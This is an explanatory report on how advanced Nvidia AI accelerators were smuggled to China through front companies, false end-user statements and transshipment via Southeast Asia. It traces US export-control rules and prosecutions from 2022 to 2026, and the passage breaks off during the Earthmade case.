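# AI chip smuggling cases and what they show about tracing the chip supply chain

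## How AI chips travel from maker to data centre, and who can see them

AI chip smuggling is the movement of advanced processors to buyers whom export-control law bars from having them. These processors are accelerators, chips built for training and running AI models, and the best-known are the A100, H100, H200 and B300 from the American company Nvidia. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. Between 2023 and 2026, prosecutors, customs officers and reporters documented accelerators that reached China, or that they suspected of reaching it, through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Taiwan and other places.

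Export-control officials call this diversion, meaning the movement of controlled goods to a destination or user other than the one declared or permitted. It often involves transshipment, in which goods pass through a third country on the way to their real destination, and re-export, the shipment of US-origin goods from one foreign country to another. Most diverted accelerators moved inside servers rather than as loose chips. These servers are complete computers that often hold eight accelerators, weigh more than 100 kilograms and cost several hundred thousand dollars. A few pallets can therefore be very valuable, and shipping each one creates some paperwork.

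### From the factory to the rented server

Nvidia designs its accelerators and has other companies manufacture them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. Each finished unit has a serial number, which Nvidia's sales records link to the customer who received it. That customer is usually a server maker, such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or a distributor that supplies smaller server makers, rather than the company that will run the chip.

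The server maker installs the accelerators and normally keeps a list of the parts in each machine, because it has to honour the warranty. The list links each chip's serial number to the server's. From then on, the server maker knows more than Nvidia about where the chip is, although a repair claim can bring a particular chip back to Nvidia's attention.

Servers then go to the final buyer directly or through resellers. Each sale produces a purchase order, an invoice and often an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will operate the equipment and where. These papers stay with the two parties to the sale. If a server passes through two resellers, the four companies involved each hold part of its sales history, and none of them needs to see all of it.

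Governments collect records when chips cross a border. A company that ships from the United States files an electronic declaration with the goods' value and quantity, the foreign recipient, the country of ultimate destination, and either a licence number or a code for "no licence required". US agencies can search these filings, but the law keeps them from the public. A server assembled in Taiwan or Malaysia may go to an Asian data centre without passing through the United States. US controls still apply to it, because they cover certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes that coverage as worldwide for advanced computing goods. But no one files a US export declaration for the shipment. The customs services at each end hold the declarations, and the airline holds the waybill.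 The tariff heading on the form may cover computers in general, which makes an AI server hard to distinguish from an ordinary one.

The last buyer in the chain is often a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips in data centres. Many neoclouds lease floor space and power from a separate data-centre operator. The operator has the lease, the access log and the electricity meter, while the neocloud has the inventory of machines, the customer accounts and the usage logs. The usage logs, which governments do not routinely receive, are the only record in the chain that connects a chip with the people whose models run on it.

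### Three questions, four observers

Observability is how reliably someone can establish where chips are, who holds them and who uses them. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, some of them in Malaysia, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A chip in one of the Malaysian data centres belongs to a Singaporean company and is used by a Chinese one, so confirming its location would not identify its user.

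Nvidia and the server makers are closest to the start of the chain. They know the first buyer of every unit and can refuse to sell to a customer they distrust. They have the best early records, but because they earn money from each sale, they also have a reason not to examine those records closely.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives export declarations and licence applications, and it can demand company records. It can also carry out end-use checks, in which officials visit a site to confirm that exported goods are where the paperwork says they are and are being used for the declared purpose. BIS depends on the host government's cooperation when it works abroad. Customs and police in the transit countries can open a crate or question a local director on their own authority, but they see only their own territory and the declarations made there, and they prosecute breaches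 of their own law.

Reporters and researchers without access to company files work from purchased trade data, court papers, leaked documents and whatever buyers or sellers publish. They cannot compel anyone to answer, but they do not need jurisdiction, and they can compare records from several countries that no single customs service would think to combine.

The Megaspeed investigation involved three of these observers. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement, reported by ABC News, that Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month. Commerce agents and Singaporean officers made on-site checks, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal probe. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)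 reports that Singapore and Malaysia have each said they were investigating whether equipment routed through Malaysia had gone onward contrary to declarations or applicable rules. The diversion remains a suspicion. Because the statement gives only a year for the start of the inquiry, Commerce could have asked Nvidia for its sales records anywhere from four to seventeen months after opening it.

### The rules, in date order

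Whether a shipment left a file with BIS depends on the rule in force that day.

On 7 October 2022, BIS began to require a licence for sending the most powerful accelerators to China. BIS measures power by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The A100's TPP is about 5,000, just above the threshold of 4,800. The rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips above a set rate, so Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800, versions with slower links that it could lawfully sell in China.

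BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued in October 2023 and in force from 17 November, closed that opening. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the agency dropped the link-speed test, adopted a measure of performance density (TPP relative to the chip's area), and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries. It added countries because it had seen Chinese entities obtain restricted goods through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), which names Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among the additions. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil were not on the list.

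Under the 2023 rule, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China also needed a licence, wherever in the world it took delivery. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement had never lapsed.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced accelerators to almost any country. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes its three groups of countries: the United States and 18 allies with no limits, China and other arms-embargoed countries with a presumption of refusal, and all others with a default allocation of 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies were due to comply from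 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The announcement, in BIS's *News and Updates*, lists additional licensing requirements for Malaysia and Thailand, "due to known instances of diversion", among that day's actions. But *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that the rule of November 2026 imposed licensing requirements on those countries for the first time, and BIS's guidance of May 2026 mentions no separate requirement for either. The 2025 measure probably never took general effect, but BIS has not clarified this.

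On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. BIS implemented this in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review from 15 January 2026. The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. It also requires the Chinese recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, case-by-case review appears to apply only to chips that first enter the United States and are subject to a 25 per cent tariff. An H200 lawfully exported to China therefore has a US import entry, a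 test report, a licence and an export declaration, which is probably more official paperwork than one sold to an ordinary customer in Singapore would have.

BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removed the Diffusion Rule and created a licence requirement for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. For physical shipments, the main change is a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS judges to "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement depends on the destination, whatever the intended use, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries. BIS will decide applications case by case, weighing how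 well the destination enforces its own export controls and works with the agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. Goods already in transit had 30 days to arrive under the old terms, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

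The table applies these rules to accelerators of the H100 and H200 class.

| In force from | Buyer in China | Company in Malaysia or Singapore with a Chinese parent | Company in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| 17 November 2023 | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| January 2025 (Diffusion Rule, never enforced) | Licence | Licence | Licence on paper, none in practice |
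| 15 January 2026 | Licence, reviewed case by case | Licence | None in practice |
| 19 November 2026 | Licence, reviewed case by case | Licence | Licence, or monthly reports if the parent is American |

### The file that did not exist

Until November 2026, an exporter could send H100 servers to a Malaysian or Singaporean company without seeking permission, so long as the company had no Chinese parent and the exporter did not know the servers were going to a forbidden destination. The exporter decided for itself whether these conditions were met, largely from what the customer had told it.

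A licence would have given BIS more information, and earlier. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US trade regulations, an application for AI chips must now include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and BIS generally limits the licensed quantity to the quantity ordered. The agency therefore knows before shipment who is buying, how many units, and for whom. Some licences also require reports after shipment. For certain high-performance computers, the report must give the end user's name and address, the carrier, the waybill number and the machines' serial numbers. An inspector can then visit that address and check the serial numbers on the machines against the report.

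Without a licence, the same facts are spread across the companies in the chain. Exporters must keep their records for five years, but BIS sees them only if it asks, and it has to know whom to ask about. The request to Nvidia about Megaspeed in May 2025 fits this pattern. Importing countries can set their own requirements, as Malaysia did in July 2025 when it introduced a permit for the onward export of American AI chips, but BIS cannot open a transit country's permit files at will.

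The gap was large because so much trade passed through the region. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. It attributes most of this to data centres built to rent computing power to China, a trade that looked lawful at the time, and says some was probably due to diversion. Import totals cannot distinguish the two, because a server that stays in Johor adds the same amount to Malaysia's import figures as one that leaves for Shenzhen a week later.

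The five-country requirement does not apply to equipment already delivered. Most accelerators that entered those countries before 19 November 2026 came without a licence file and will not get one by staying there. The rule's separate control on data centres does cover some installed chips. An operator that already rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, as A&O Shearman notes, and one that begins to do so later also needs a licence. Licence applications still rely on statements by interested parties. A purchase order submitted to BIS may name a false end user, but the agency then has a name to check and a date from which to start.

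### What a discovered case can prove

Unlike ordinary trade records, a documented case of diversion shows where a particular set of servers went, with varying certainty depending on whether the evidence is a guilty plea, an inspection or a seizure. An analyst can then check what information each observer had on the day of shipment, such as what was on the server maker's order form, what destination the export declaration gave, and whether anyone had visited the declared address. If the records already contradicted each other, the failure was that nobody compared them. If they were consistent but false, only inspecting the hardware could have exposed the scheme. The time between the shipment and the first suspicion shows how late the diversion was detected.

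The evidence varies in quality. A guilty plea or a jury's verdict settles facts that an indictment only alleges, and prosecutors choose which facts to put in an indictment. Press reports may rest on documents or on unnamed people. A case with strong evidence of what an export declaration contained may have weak evidence of where the chips were eventually used.

Hindsight also makes warning signs look more reliable than they are. A newly founded buyer with a tiny office looks damning once the servers have turned up in China, but plenty of honest start-ups have tiny offices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 sales end in diversion, and that a certain warning sign appears in 90 of those 100 and in 5 per cent of the 9,900 honest sales. An investigator who followed up every warning would open 585 files and find diversion in 90 of them, about 15 per cent. The sign is useful, but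 most of the sales it flags would be honest. Case files cover only the diverted sales, so they cannot show how often the sign appears in honest ones, and judging whether a company should have noticed requires both rates.

The known smuggling cases include only schemes that someone discovered. If informants exposed seven of ten known schemes, that would not show that informants are the best detection method, because nobody knows how many schemes went undetected. The known cases also lean towards schemes that left contradictory paperwork, involved many people or passed through countries whose police cooperate with the United States. Small, careful operations with consistent documents are the least likely to appear in court records.

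The bias overstates how often methods succeed, but it distorts the evidence of failures much less. If a shipment passed an observer who noticed nothing, that miss is real, however the case later came to light. A case in which a method worked shows that it worked at least once, but the number of times it failed unnoticed remains unknown.

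## Front companies and false end-user statements

Sellers of AI servers rely largely on what buyers tell them, so someone who wants accelerators for a customer in China can have an intermediary company sign for the goods. Three American prosecutions show how sellers of Nvidia hardware dealt with such companies between 2023 and 2025. Some of the chips left the United States in the Tampa and Houston cases, but none did in the case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English.

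### What the seller sees

The seller can see which account a payment came from, but not how the money got there. It also has the end-user statement, which may consist of several forms. The Californian server company in the Zheng case used two, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. An "Advanced Computing Certification" stated that the servers were not destined for China or any other country under heightened export requirements, and an "End User Certification" named a Thai company as the end user. A signed form makes a lie easier to prosecute, but it doesn't help the seller detect one.

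The seller asks for company records to test the declaration. In a June 2023 group chat, Kelly told English that the seller needed more details about his company, its customers and its revenue. He mentioned a large American reseller that had a good public website, presentations and quarterly earnings reports. English allegedly replied, "I'm not breaking my back. I fake these weeks ago." A young private company writes most of its own records, so the seller may have little independent material to check them against.

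Server makers do not decide alone which orders ship, because Nvidia supplies the accelerators and reviews at least some of the orders. In November 2026, Dell and Super Micro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would block their orders from shipping, according to a Financial Times report relayed by ChinaTechNews in *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026).

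In 2026, Nvidia more than halved the number of Asian customers cleared to buy its AI chips and tightened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026), published in July. Nvidia employees now visit customers' data centres, verify contracts and interview end users, with the US Commerce Department taking part, according to *Chip AI vẫn tuồn vào Trung Quốc suốt nhiều năm*, Soha's Vietnamese summary of Financial Times reporting. Companies that lose clearance can fix the problems and reapply.

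Nvidia also requires companies that rent out computing power to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. Sales representatives and regional managers reportedly passed this condition on by word of mouth, and it applies to future deals. An unwritten condition is hard for anyone outside the company to confirm, and revenue shares do not show whether a particular server has stayed where the customer installed it.

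Buyers of Nvidia's high-end servers must certify how and where they use the machines and accept in-person inspections, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. But Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have a financial interest in the sale.

### The property firm in Tampa

Prosecutors say that Janford Realtor LLC, of Tampa, Florida, bought Nvidia accelerators for buyers in China. Despite its name, the firm never took part in a property transaction. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) sets out the allegations against Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, who owned and controlled Janford, and against Brian Raymond and Jing Chen. The indictment alleges that the conspiracy ran from September 2023 to November 2025 and used a route through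 Malaysia and Thailand.

The first two exports allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. Prosecutors say the group falsified paperwork, wrote fake contracts and lied about where the chips were going. They have not published an end-user statement from Janford with the charges.

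At least one seller may not have been deceived. According to *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025), the indictment describes Raymond as the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia products. His Alabama company, Bitworks, acquired the hardware legally and then sold it to Janford, according to Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*. Whoever sold to Bitworks would have had accurate records of a real distributor. A property firm like Janford is an odd customer for hundreds of AI chips, but prosecutors allege that Raymond, the person best placed to notice, was part of the plan. Ho allegedly bought from other vendors too, but what they asked him is not public.

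The payments left a clearer trail than the sales papers. The conspirators allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. A vendor that Janford paid would have seen a payment from a Florida company, but investigators with access to bank records could trace the money one step further back.

Agents arrested Ho, Raymond and Chen on 19 November 2025, about thirteen months after the exports began, and Li around the same time. The Justice Department credits three agencies with the investigation but does not explain how they learned of the scheme. All four defendants are presumed innocent unless a court convicts them. In the latest count, published on a minor technology site on 30 November 2026, Faisal (2026) reported in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* that two of eleven defendants in four cases, including the Tampa case, had pleaded guilty.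 If that is right, at least two of the four Tampa defendants had not.

### A domestic sale in Houston

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global LLC, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities in the Houston scheme, so its main facts rest on more than an accusation. The Justice Department made the pleas public that December in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, under the name Operation Gatekeeper. The announcement came on the same day as President Trump's decision on the H200, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026).

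Hsu said in his plea agreement that Hao Global had initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for around $160 million. The Justice Department says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Both totals include chips that never left the United States.

The October 2024 purchase was for 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight accelerators, and cost $10.8 million. According to court papers reported by The Wire China, Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the chips were for an end user in the United States. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Because Hsu had described a domestic sale, Lenovo had no foreign end user to verify and no export of its own to license. A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina in November, and they reached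 Hong Kong via New York and Singapore.

For his next purchase, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Lenovo could see the deposit from its Houston customer, but the transfer from Hong Kong was in Hao Global's bank records.

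Company registers would not have been enough to establish who was behind Fortune Global either. On paper, its sole owner is a person named Wang Lei. The Wire China connected it to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, because its website was registered with a Shengda email address and one of its suppliers had described it as a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. Reporters can trace such connections without access to sales files, but they need a name to start from, which in this case came from court papers.

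Lenovo and Hsu agreed to split the January order into three parts, beginning with 32 baseboards. BIS agents detained the goods in February 2025, when Hsu tried to export them through Atlanta. Prosecutors allege that the group then sent chips to warehouses around New York, where workers under the direction of Fanyue Gong covered Nvidia's labels and barcodes with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN". Investigators found five instances of relabelling. Someone looking only at the outside of a relabelled board could not match it to the seller's records.

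In early May 2025, agents received a tip that pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse were bound for China, and an undercover agent went there two days later. Agents removed the goods. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and offered a $1 million ransom. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly organised a team to inspect the chips on 27 May. The ransom arrived in a government-controlled account, and when three lorries came for the goods the next day, agents detained the shipment again.

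In two cases the pallets had come from a vendor in Massachusetts rather than from Hsu, so Lenovo was not the warehouse's only supplier. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Erich Grunewald, a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether a company in Lenovo's position should have done better checks. Even the whole $160 million would have been less than 1 per cent of the $17.7 billion that Lenovo's infrastructure business earned in 2025. But it was a very large sum for a Houston shell company, so a reviewer who compared the order with the buyer's size, rather than with Lenovo's other sales, would have had more reason to ask questions.

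Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and in early 2026 both were awaiting a jury trial in Houston. The court had set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, and he faced up to ten years in prison.

### The Thai buyers Nvidia could not verify

Zheng, Kelly and English allegedly began working together in May 2023. That October, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million on behalf of a company in Thailand, and 600 of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. He signed the Advanced Computing Certification. The complaint does not name the companies, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* links the servers to Super Micro, and Nvidia answered the magazine's questions as the chip maker.

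In January 2024 English paid more than $20 million towards the order and asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about the coming compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. The contradiction was in the seller's own file, but it surfaced only because the buyers made a careless request. In early February Nvidia tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through.

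English tried again in April 2024 on behalf of a different Thai company. He asked the same seller for 500 servers and signed an End User Certification, but this deal also failed. A record of the people behind rejected orders would have caught the second attempt, but a list of rejected companies would not have, because the company was new to the seller.

Nvidia and Super Micro alerted law enforcement, the Daily Signal reports, citing the complaint. Prosecutors also have the group's messages, including one from March 2024 in which Zheng told Kelly not to mention China in a pitch to potential partners. Border or police records may have led to some of this material, since CRN reports that authorities seized Kelly's phone at Newark on 13 February 2026. Prosecutors filed the complaints on 20 March, more than two years after Nvidia tried and failed to verify the buyer. Agents arrested Zheng two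 days later, and Kelly and English surrendered on 25 March. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

### Who stopped which order

| Order | Stated end user | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: 750 servers (Zheng case, alleged) | Company in Thailand | Nvidia could not verify the user; no sale |
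| April 2024: 500 servers (Zheng case, alleged) | Another company in Thailand | No sale |
| October 2024: 60 H100 baseboards (Houston, admitted) | User in the United States | Reached Hong Kong |
| October 2024 to January 2025: 400 A100s (Tampa, alleged) | Not published | Exported to China |
| January 2025: 300 baseboards (Houston, admitted) | AI company in Thailand | BIS detained the initial shipment |
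| Later Tampa orders: ten supercomputers and 50 H200s (alleged) | Not published | Law enforcement stopped the exports |

The sellers' own checks stopped only the Zheng orders, and they worked because they went beyond the documents and included an attempt to reach the supposed user. Hsu also named a Thai company in January 2025, but accounts of that order mention no similar attempt. In October 2024 he had claimed that the user was American, which gave Lenovo even less reason to try. If a rule makes sellers check foreign buyers most closely, smugglers can avoid the closest checks by buying domestically and exporting later.

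Sellers may also have turned away other doubtful customers without telling anyone, and those refusals would not appear in court files.

### What Nvidia says it can see

Nvidia's public statements have changed as the cases accumulated. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. By then Hsu's H100 boards had reached Hong Kong, BIS had detained his Atlanta shipment, and agents were at work in the New Jersey warehouse. Nvidia may not have known any of this, because the court papers stayed sealed until December. But more than a year earlier it had failed to verify the Thai buyer of 600 servers. That was at most evidence of an attempted diversion, so Huang's statement was literally consistent with it, but the statement gave listeners little idea of what the company had already come across.

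According to GZERO Media, Huang has also argued that AI servers are too big to smuggle. The Houston boards were not complete servers, and a courier flew them out of New York. A large shipment is harder to hide from someone who is looking for it, but size matters less when the paperwork makes the goods look ordinary to everyone who handles them.

Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* paraphrases Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo as saying, after the Tampa arrests, that a "rigorous" export-control system tracks all transactions in the company's accelerators, including sales of older models on secondary markets. If the paraphrase is accurate, the claim is hard to reconcile with 400 A100s allegedly reaching China through a Florida property firm. Rizzo added that Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products. That policy makes smuggled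 chips less useful, but it also gives their owners no reason to file repair claims that might reveal them.

In a statement to CRN, Nvidia cited the Zheng complaint as proof that its "due diligence process works well". The claim is fair for those orders, since the defendants received no chips. The Houston case involved a different link in the supply chain. Nvidia sold to Lenovo, which sold to Hao Global, which sold to the company in Shenzhen.

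On 3 December 2026 Huang described much the same chain to the Senate Banking Committee. He acknowledged that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China, and placed the problem "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. He attributed the smuggling to a complicated supply chain and insisted that Nvidia had complied with all US export-control laws and had never knowingly diverted its technology. He said Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed and had found no proof that the firm smuggled chips.

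The phrase exactly describes the Shenzhen company in the Houston case. But Hao Global, the company that lied, bought from one of Nvidia's customers, and Nvidia had examined a buyer at that distance in February 2024. Its power to halt server makers' sales across four countries in November 2026 also extends to such buyers. Nvidia may be unable to trace every server to its last owner, but it can ask who is buying from Lenovo or Super Micro. The argument against asking every time is that it costs too much when most buyers are honest. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that aiming for zero smuggling would not be cost-effective, although he favoured asking companies for more due diligence.

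Nvidia's legal defence depends on what it knew. US export regulations treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and let investigators infer that awareness from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. No one has charged Nvidia with abetting smuggling, but officials have said it should have noticed warning signs, such as a Thai buyer in the Super Micro case that lacked the data-centre capacity for the servers it ordered. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity rather than a red flag, and that American companies follow US laws "as they are", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

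Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, took a harsher view. In her opening statement (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), she accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify chip sales to China. The hearings did not establish who runs the checks at Nvidia. According to The Korea Times, lawmakers said Huang had portrayed the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export-control compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it.

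## Export declarations and the route through third countries

After a server maker accepts an order, the next record a government can search is the export declaration. In the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files one electronically before the goods leave, at least two hours before departure for air cargo. Two California cases depend on what these filings can reveal. Prosecutors have charged the owners of two small companies with sending Nvidia hardware to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

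### What the declaration contains

An export declaration lists the exporter, the port, the carrier and the "ultimate consignee", the foreign party that will receive the goods. If a forwarder will handle the goods on the way, the exporter can list it separately as an intermediate consignee. For each type of item, the exporter enters a goods code, a short description, the quantity, the weight and the value. The exporter also enters the country of ultimate destination, meaning the last country it knows the goods are going to when they leave. If the exporter later learns that the goods were going elsewhere, it has to correct the declaration.

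The export declaration has no field for who paid for the goods or who owns the consignee. An exporter who ignored a Malaysian buyer's Chinese parent company, and therefore the need for a licence, could fill in the form exactly as if the buyer were locally owned.

The goods code comes from a tariff schedule, and the first six digits of each code are the same in nearly every country. Accelerators usually fall under one of three codes, depending on how much of a computer they are built into, although customs services sometimes disagree about which code applies to boards.

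| Code | AI hardware it covers | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers, and desktop computers shipped without screen and keyboard |
| 8473.30 | Circuit boards carrying accelerators | Motherboards, memory modules, computer cases |
| 8542.31 | Loose chips | Processors for phones, cars and washing machines |

None of these codes identifies a model. An H200 server has the same code as an office file server, and countries can compare their figures only by the six digits their codes share. American filings also have a field for BIS's own control number, which is more useful because AI servers come under 4A090 and the chips themselves under 3A090. But an A100 server and an H200 server share a number, and exporters classify their own goods, so someone who wants to hide an AI server can enter the number for an ordinary one.

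The declared value is often more informative than the code. One order in the second California case was for 27 servers at a total of about $7.614 million, or $282,000 each. An ordinary server might cost $10,000, so an analyst with access to the filings could identify the AI servers by dividing value by quantity. This would also flag lawful AI servers bound for Malaysian data centres, and it works only if the filings are honest. In the Houston case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the export papers for relabelled chips described them as generic computer parts.

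### The leg after arrival

The U.S. Department of Justice describes the US licence requirement as covering both export and re-export to China and Hong Kong, so a company in Kuala Lumpur that sends an H100 server to Shenzhen without a licence breaks US rules. The company files its export papers with Malaysian customs, though, and US customs receives no copy. US exporters must state on the commercial invoice for controlled goods that the buyer may not send them elsewhere without US approval, but nobody has to report back on whether the buyer complied.

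An exporter can fill in every field correctly and the servers can still leave the destination country the following week. An honest exporter whose customer later resells to China and a dishonest one who arranged the Chinese sale beforehand will both enter "Malaysia" as the destination. The second entry is false because the exporter knew the servers were going to China, but customs officers cannot see that on the form. Prosecutors have to prove that knowledge from messages, contracts and bank records.

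Some entries do look odd on their face. BIS's published list of warning signs for exporters includes a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Forwarders move other people's goods and have little use for AI servers themselves.

### ALX Solutions: at least 21 shipments to shipping companies

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions Inc. from El Monte, near Los Angeles. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, they exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted technology to China between October 2022 and July 2025 without applying for a licence. They founded the company shortly after the licence requirement began, according to the complaint. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reports that the exports included H100 chips.

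Investigators compared export records with business records and company websites and identified a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones, all to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. US customs already had most of the information needed to notice that a single exporter had repeatedly sent expensive hardware to forwarders over two years, and a web search would have shown what business the recipients were in. The government has not disclosed when anyone first compared the filings, so the export records may have started the investigation or only supported one that began with a tip.

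The December 2024 shipment allegedly carried a false label. The department's account is unclear, but it seems to mean that the label described graphics processors that could be exported freely to China, while the boxes contained ones that could not. A customs officer who knew Nvidia's product range could have caught this by opening a box, but not by reading the declaration alone.

The payments ALX received did not match its shipping records. It received no money from the companies to which it had supposedly exported the goods, but it received many payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. ALX's bank could see where the money came from but had no reason to hold the export filings, which were with US customs, and customs could not see the account.

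To narrow this gap, in November 2023 BIS and FinCEN, the Treasury unit that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, gave banks a common search term to include in any report that might concern export-control evasion. Such a report on ALX would have been useful, but these reports are secret by law, so outsiders cannot learn whether a bank sent one.

A mismatch of this kind is a reason to ask questions, but it is far from proof. Trading groups often pay through an affiliate in Hong Kong, so an exporter with one Chinese payer and one Singaporean consignee may be dealing with two branches of the same firm. The pattern at ALX is harder to explain innocently because the named recipients allegedly never paid for anything.

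The evidence of intent came last, in the week before the charges, when agents searched the ALX office and seized both defendants' phones. The phones contained messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law. Geng surrendered on 2 August 2025 and agents arrested Yang the same day, nearly three years after the alleged exports began and about eight months after the December shipment. The defendants entered no pleas at their first hearing and are presumed innocent.

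### Earthmade: 27 servers to Kuala Lumpur

Greg Lui owned Earthmade Computer Inc., in the City of Industry, a few miles from El Monte. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026 for conspiracy to violate export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, and agents arrested him on 1 October. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) puts the value of the servers above $300 million. According to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail because of a "serious risk" that he would flee. He too is presumed innocent.

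The indictment alleges that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and unnamed partners bought servers from American manufacturers, gave the manufacturers false papers about the end users, and had forwarders ship the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026) is the main source for one order that can be followed almost from start to finish.

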